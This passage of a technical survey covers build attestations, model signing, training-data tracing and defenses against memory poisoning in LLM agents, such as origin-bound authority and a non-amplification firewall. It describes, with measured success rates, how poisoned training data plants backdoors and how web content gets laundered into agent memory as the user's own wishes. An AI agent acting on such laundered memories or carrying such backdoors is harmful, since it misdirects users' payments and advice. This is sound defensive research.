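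A signature also doesn't show that a program matches its source code. A build attestation is meant to show this. It is a signed statement from the service that builds the program, naming the source code and the build process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, defines build levels for these records. The first level only requires a record to exist. Higher levels require a hosted service to sign it and to keep separate builds from interfering with one another.

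Reproducible builds reduce the need to trust any single build service. Developers set up the build so that the same source code always produces the same file, then several people build it independently and compare hashes. If one build server has added a hidden function, its file won't match the others. But a logic bomb in the source code will appear in every copy, so the hashes will still match.

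These methods still make inspection easier, because a reviewer can read the matching source code instead of the compiled program.

### Malicious packages with valid records

A malicious package can carry a valid attestation, as the June 2026 attack on Red Hat known as Miasma showed. Microsoft (2026) counted 32 malicious Red Hat packages, in more than 90 versions, on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. They carried "authentic provenance signatures". According to Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, the packages had a combined total of about 80,000 downloads a week, and their attestations were accurate. Red Hat's own build pipeline had produced the packages from code that an attacker had altered.

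Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms the compromise. Red Hat initially found that someone had used a compromised GitHub account to push unauthorized changes to its repositories. The bulletin does not discuss the attestations, so the evidence that they were valid comes from Microsoft and Unit 42. Red Hat removed the malicious versions and said that, on current findings, customers did not need to do anything. The packages are part of the web interface for its cloud console, and Red Hat did not release a new version of the console during the attack.

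Most of the harm began at installation, when the malware started stealing login credentials, so it was not mainly a delayed trigger. However, Microsoft found that it could also delete the maintainer's files in some circumstances. A package containing a logic bomb set to trigger in 2028 would have received the same valid attestation.

Similar failures occurred in other attacks in 2026. In May, attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, an open-source JavaScript project, with attestations that pointed to the correct repository. SLSA (2026) says of this attack that valid provenance did not protect users. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of a package in August, all with valid provenance. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*,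 reports another case in September.

Reproducible builds might not have stopped Miasma either. If the attacker's code was in the source that the pipeline used, an independent build would have contained it too. A rule that accepts only reviewed source code might have worked better, since Unit 42 reports that the malicious changes bypassed code review. Software with a valid attestation is still worth scanning.

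### Signing models and recording how they were trained

Signing a model works much like signing a program. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. Changing a single weight, or a template file that ships with the model, invalidates the signature. But a backdoor from poisoned training data is already in the weights when the developer signs them, so the signature doesn't reveal it.

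A signature can confirm which account a model came from, but that gives a user little reason to trust the model if they don't know the signer.

A record of fine-tuning can help more, because it would list the exact base model, training data and settings. Khilar's weight scanner requires the right base model, and knowing the learning rate and adapter rank helps an auditor avoid false alarms from such detectors.

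An auditor could check the record by repeating the fine-tuning. Even without tampering, two runs rarely produce identical weights, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time, so the auditor must decide how much difference to allow. This may work for some backdoors, such as those Pallakonda and colleagues detected by comparing a model's weights with those of a clean model trained by the same recipe. Repeating a large model's pretraining would be far too expensive for almost any auditor.

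A complete record would also have to show how the developer chose the random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that manipulating those numbers alone can hide a backdoor in some networks.

### Tracing training text

For training data, the basic record is each document's address and collection date. If a developer later learns that a website serves poisoned pages, they can use the record to find and remove them. The record doesn't help them find 250 bad documents among billions if nobody has reported the source. Accepting text only from trusted publishers would exclude most of the web, though it is more realistic for a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples.

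A web page's address also identifies the site but not necessarily the writer. If a record contained only the address, a stranger's comment on the page would appear to come from the site.

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches a model's training data for long passages that appear word for word in the model's answer. It shows the documents that contain them, usually within seconds. The tool needs a searchable copy of the full training text, which few developers publish.

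An investigator who had seen the model produce a fixed hostile sentence could use such a tool to look for that sentence in the training data. The matching documents might then reveal the trigger. The search would be much less useful for a backdoor that switches the model's language, because a French answer could match a lot of harmless French text. It would probably not find the indirect poisoned examples that Draganov and colleagues made. Since a match doesn't prove that a document caused the behavior, the investigator would still have to test the suspected trigger on the model.

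Like influence methods, tracing usually starts after someone has seen the payload. One exception might be searching the training text for the phrases that Microsoft's backdoor scanner extracts from a model. If a strange phrase appeared in 250 documents, always before the same kind of answer, that would be strong evidence of poisoning. Nobody has published a test of this combination.

### How a summary loses its source

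An agent can lose track of where a memory came from during ordinary use. Many agents save a short summary of what they read, and the summary may leave out the source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a web page recommends a workflow and the agent saves a note describing it as the user's own. A filter that looks for suspicious commands does not flag the note. In a later session, the agent treats the workflow as something the user wanted.

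Xu and colleagues measured how often this happened when several small and medium-sized language models wrote the memories. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle banking, travel and office work, the models saved outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something similar in 96% to 100% of the malicious cases. With one 3-billion-parameter model, the rate was 99.0%, but the agent carried out the attacker's action in only 8.3% of cases. A test that counted only completed attacks would have missed most of these false memories. The instructions asked the models for helpful notes and did not ask them to track sources, which probably raised the rates.

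Asking the model to mention the source in the note didn't stop the attacks. In a test with 30 malicious cases, attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time with ordinary notes and 96.7% of the time with notes that included readable information about their sources. Asking a model to work out the source later didn't help either. A strict version of that check blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive one let through 98.4% of attacks. The source label has to be stored separately from the text, where the model can't rewrite it.

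Signing each entry protects against a narrower attack, in which someone writes entries directly into the database. In Sharma's system, a server signs every entry that arrives through the normal route, and the agent ignores entries without a valid signature. This cut the attack's success rate from 93–100% to 0%. But if the agent reads a malicious message and saves its contents, the server signs that entry too, just as Red Hat's pipeline produced valid attestations for altered code.

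Sharma therefore combines signing with the random sampling of memories described earlier. In 150 trials where the agent itself wrote the bad entry, the combination reduced attack success from 65.3% to 5.3%. The score on harmless questions was 90% with signing alone and 85% with both parts. Changing the secret key also invalidates every older memory.

### Origin-bound authority

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes a system that doesn't try to judge whether an entry is malicious. It lets the agent keep and use outside content, but restricts the actions that this content can authorize. The system, published in June 2026, has four parts:

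1. **Label entries on arrival.** The software records whether an entry came from the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an outside source. It decides this from the channel and ignores what the text claims about itself.
2. **Pass the label on.** A summary of untrusted content is also untrusted. If a trusted tool receives untrusted input, its output is untrusted too.
3. **Check before acting.** Payments, changes of settings and messages that send out data all have to pass a fixed rule.
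4. **Keep a log.** Each decision goes into a record in which later changes are detectable.

The rule in step 3 concerns the detail that matters most in the action, such as the recipient of a payment. Call this detail $v$. Let $U_v$ be the set of untrusted memories that suggest it, and $C_v$ the set of independent trusted sources that confirm it. The agent may carry out action $a$ if

$$
U_v = \varnothing \;\;\vee\;\; |C_v| \ge 2 \;\;\vee\;\; \text{approved}(a),
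$$

that is, if no untrusted memory suggests the detail, if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user has approved this exact action. An approval works only once, and changing the recipient or the amount cancels it.

When an email gives a new address for a colleague, the assistant can remember the address and draft a message to it. Before sending anything sensitive there, it has to find the address in two independent trusted sources, such as the staff directory and the payroll system, or ask the user. Ten more emails with the same address would not change this requirement. This rule can treat a true note and an identical false one differently, which a filter that reads only the text cannot do.

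Louck compared the design with simplified versions of other defenses on eight models. Direct attacks left the untrusted origin visible. The others hid it through a summary, a trusted tool's output or several untrusted entries that agreed with one another:

| Defense | Direct attacks that worked | Hidden-origin attacks that worked | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
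| Score for how trustworthy the text looks | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Record of which entries derive from others | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Access control that assumes memory is clean | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The record of derivations failed against attacks through summaries because the link to the original source could disappear, and the defense treated entries without a link as safe. A stricter version treated those entries as unsafe. It stopped the summary attacks but also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear, and 74% of the attacks that passed through a trusted tool still worked.

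Origin-bound authority also worked with Mem0, even though Mem0 rewrites what it stores. The undefended agent carried out the attacker's action in 50% of trials, while the protected one did so in none of 96. Both completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions. On four attacks published by other researchers, the success rate fell from 38.2% to zero in 1,152 trials.

The rule forbids exactly the actions that counted as successful attacks, which makes the zeros less surprising. In the main tests, the software knew the true origin of every entry, and the attacker never controlled two trusted sources. The results show that the rule works when the labels are right, but they don't measure how often a real product would get them right. Louck's computer-checked proof also assumes correct labels. It covers every state of a small model with three memory entries and up to two sessions, and a further argument,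 partly done by hand, extends it to larger systems.

Louck also tested attacks that compromise trusted sources. No attack succeeded when the attacker controlled only one source. When the attacker controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded, but requiring a third confirmation stopped them. The rule counts two sources from the same organization as one. Without that provision, an attacker could get both confirmations by compromising one company, and 67% of those attacks succeeded too.

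### The non-amplification firewall

In July 2026, Xu and colleagues published a firewall based on a similar principle, that a summary should never have more authority than its source. It ranks sources from lowest to highest as unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. For a claim $q$ in memory $m$, the rule is

$$
\text{authority}(q, m) \;\le\; \min_{o \,\in\, \text{support}(q)} \text{authority}(o),
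$$

where $\text{support}(q)$ is the set of original observations behind the claim. If a note combines something the user said with something from a web page, any claim that depends on the page has only the page's authority. The only way to raise it is through an event that the platform itself records, such as the user clicking a confirmation for that particular action.

The firewall then compares this authority with the risk of the proposed action. External content is enough to authorize a lookup. Navigating to a page requires support from the user's history. Purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects require a recorded user confirmation, unless the user's current request already authorizes them. This is stricter than Louck's rule, which lets two trusted sources approve a payment without the user.

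In tests on a simulated website, Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed something on the server. Without a defense, all 20 attacks succeeded. A content filter reduced that number to 6 but also blocked all five legitimate tasks. The firewall stopped all 20 attacks and allowed all five tasks. These samples are small, but in a larger test with memories made from 3,680 web pages, the firewall again let no attacks through, while a prompt filter let through 60.9%.

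The firewall also depends on correct labels. In one test, Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the provenance information. No attack succeeded, because the firewall treats unlabeled entries as untrusted, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81.4%. Forging 10% of the user confirmations let 8.8% of attacks through, and understating the risk of 10% of actions let 11.2% through. Forged labels are more dangerous than missing ones because the firewall cannot detect them.

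Legitimate actions can also fail if the memory system doesn't retrieve the confirmation. With 20 irrelevant entries in the store, 79.4% of legitimate actions succeeded when the system retrieved ten entries, and 99.0% succeeded when it retrieved twenty.

### Payloads that don't need permission

Neither design stops a memory from influencing what an agent tells its user. Louck found that biased answers remained common under every defense tested, including origin-bound authority, so the marketing prompts that Microsoft found could still work. The agent could show where a recommendation came from, but the user would have to notice the source and judge whether to trust it.

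Split attacks like those Gao and colleagues studied may also get through. If the model works out a recipient from three separate notes, the software may not trace that recipient back to untrusted memories. Louck lists this as an open problem. Xu and colleagues point to a related problem, in which a series of low-risk actions together cause serious harm.

Both systems can help with detection indirectly. If the firewall blocks a payment to an account number that came from a web page, someone has a good reason to inspect the memory entry behind the payment, after its trigger has occurred but before the payload has done any damage. The block doesn't show that the entry is malicious, since the number may be correct.

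### What these defenses cost in everyday use

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so even a small cost per message could matter more than the occasional attack. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured four defenses on ordinary conversations with no attacks in them. Each run included 750 conversational turns and 255 questions, and Bhowmik repeated every condition three times. The revised version of the study, from September 2026, gives these results:

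| Defense | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens | How often it removed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for known attack phrases | +0.7 points | 0% | Never |
| Provenance check | +0.8 points | 0% | Never |
| Language model checks each turn before saving | +4.7 points | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Language model checks each retrieved memory | +0.6 points | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
| All four together | +4.7 points | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories |

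None of the defenses detectably reduced accuracy, but a loss of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed. The gains of 4.7 points are not good evidence of a benefit either. Blocking one turn changes which memories the system creates afterward, and accuracy on one conversation changed by 9 points even under the provenance check, which never blocked anything.

Accuracy also doesn't capture some of the effect on users, because the agent usually answered just as well without the missing memory. The check on retrieved memories withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. An outside annotator examined 50 of these removals, and Bhowmik decided four uncertain cases. The memory's content justified only two of the 50 removals.

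An earlier version of the study reported that this check reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from using a different language model to answer the questions. The remaining 1.5-point drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

The provenance check had no measured downside, but that means very little because the conversations didn't record where each turn came from. The software treated every turn as the user's own, so the check could never block anything. An assistant that reads email and web pages would be a much harder test. The study also didn't include systems that intervene when the agent is about to act, such as those by Louck and by Xu and colleagues.

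Those systems probably need little computation. Louck's rule takes about 1.3 microseconds per decision and uses no extra tokens, while a language model takes roughly two seconds to judge an entry. The burden falls mostly on the user, who has to approve legitimate actions that lack enough trusted confirmation. When Louck removed the option of approving actions through trusted sources, task success fell from 96% to 77%, so the system depends on such sources. Nobody has measured how often trusted sources would be available for ordinary requests, or how soon users would start approving actions without reading them.
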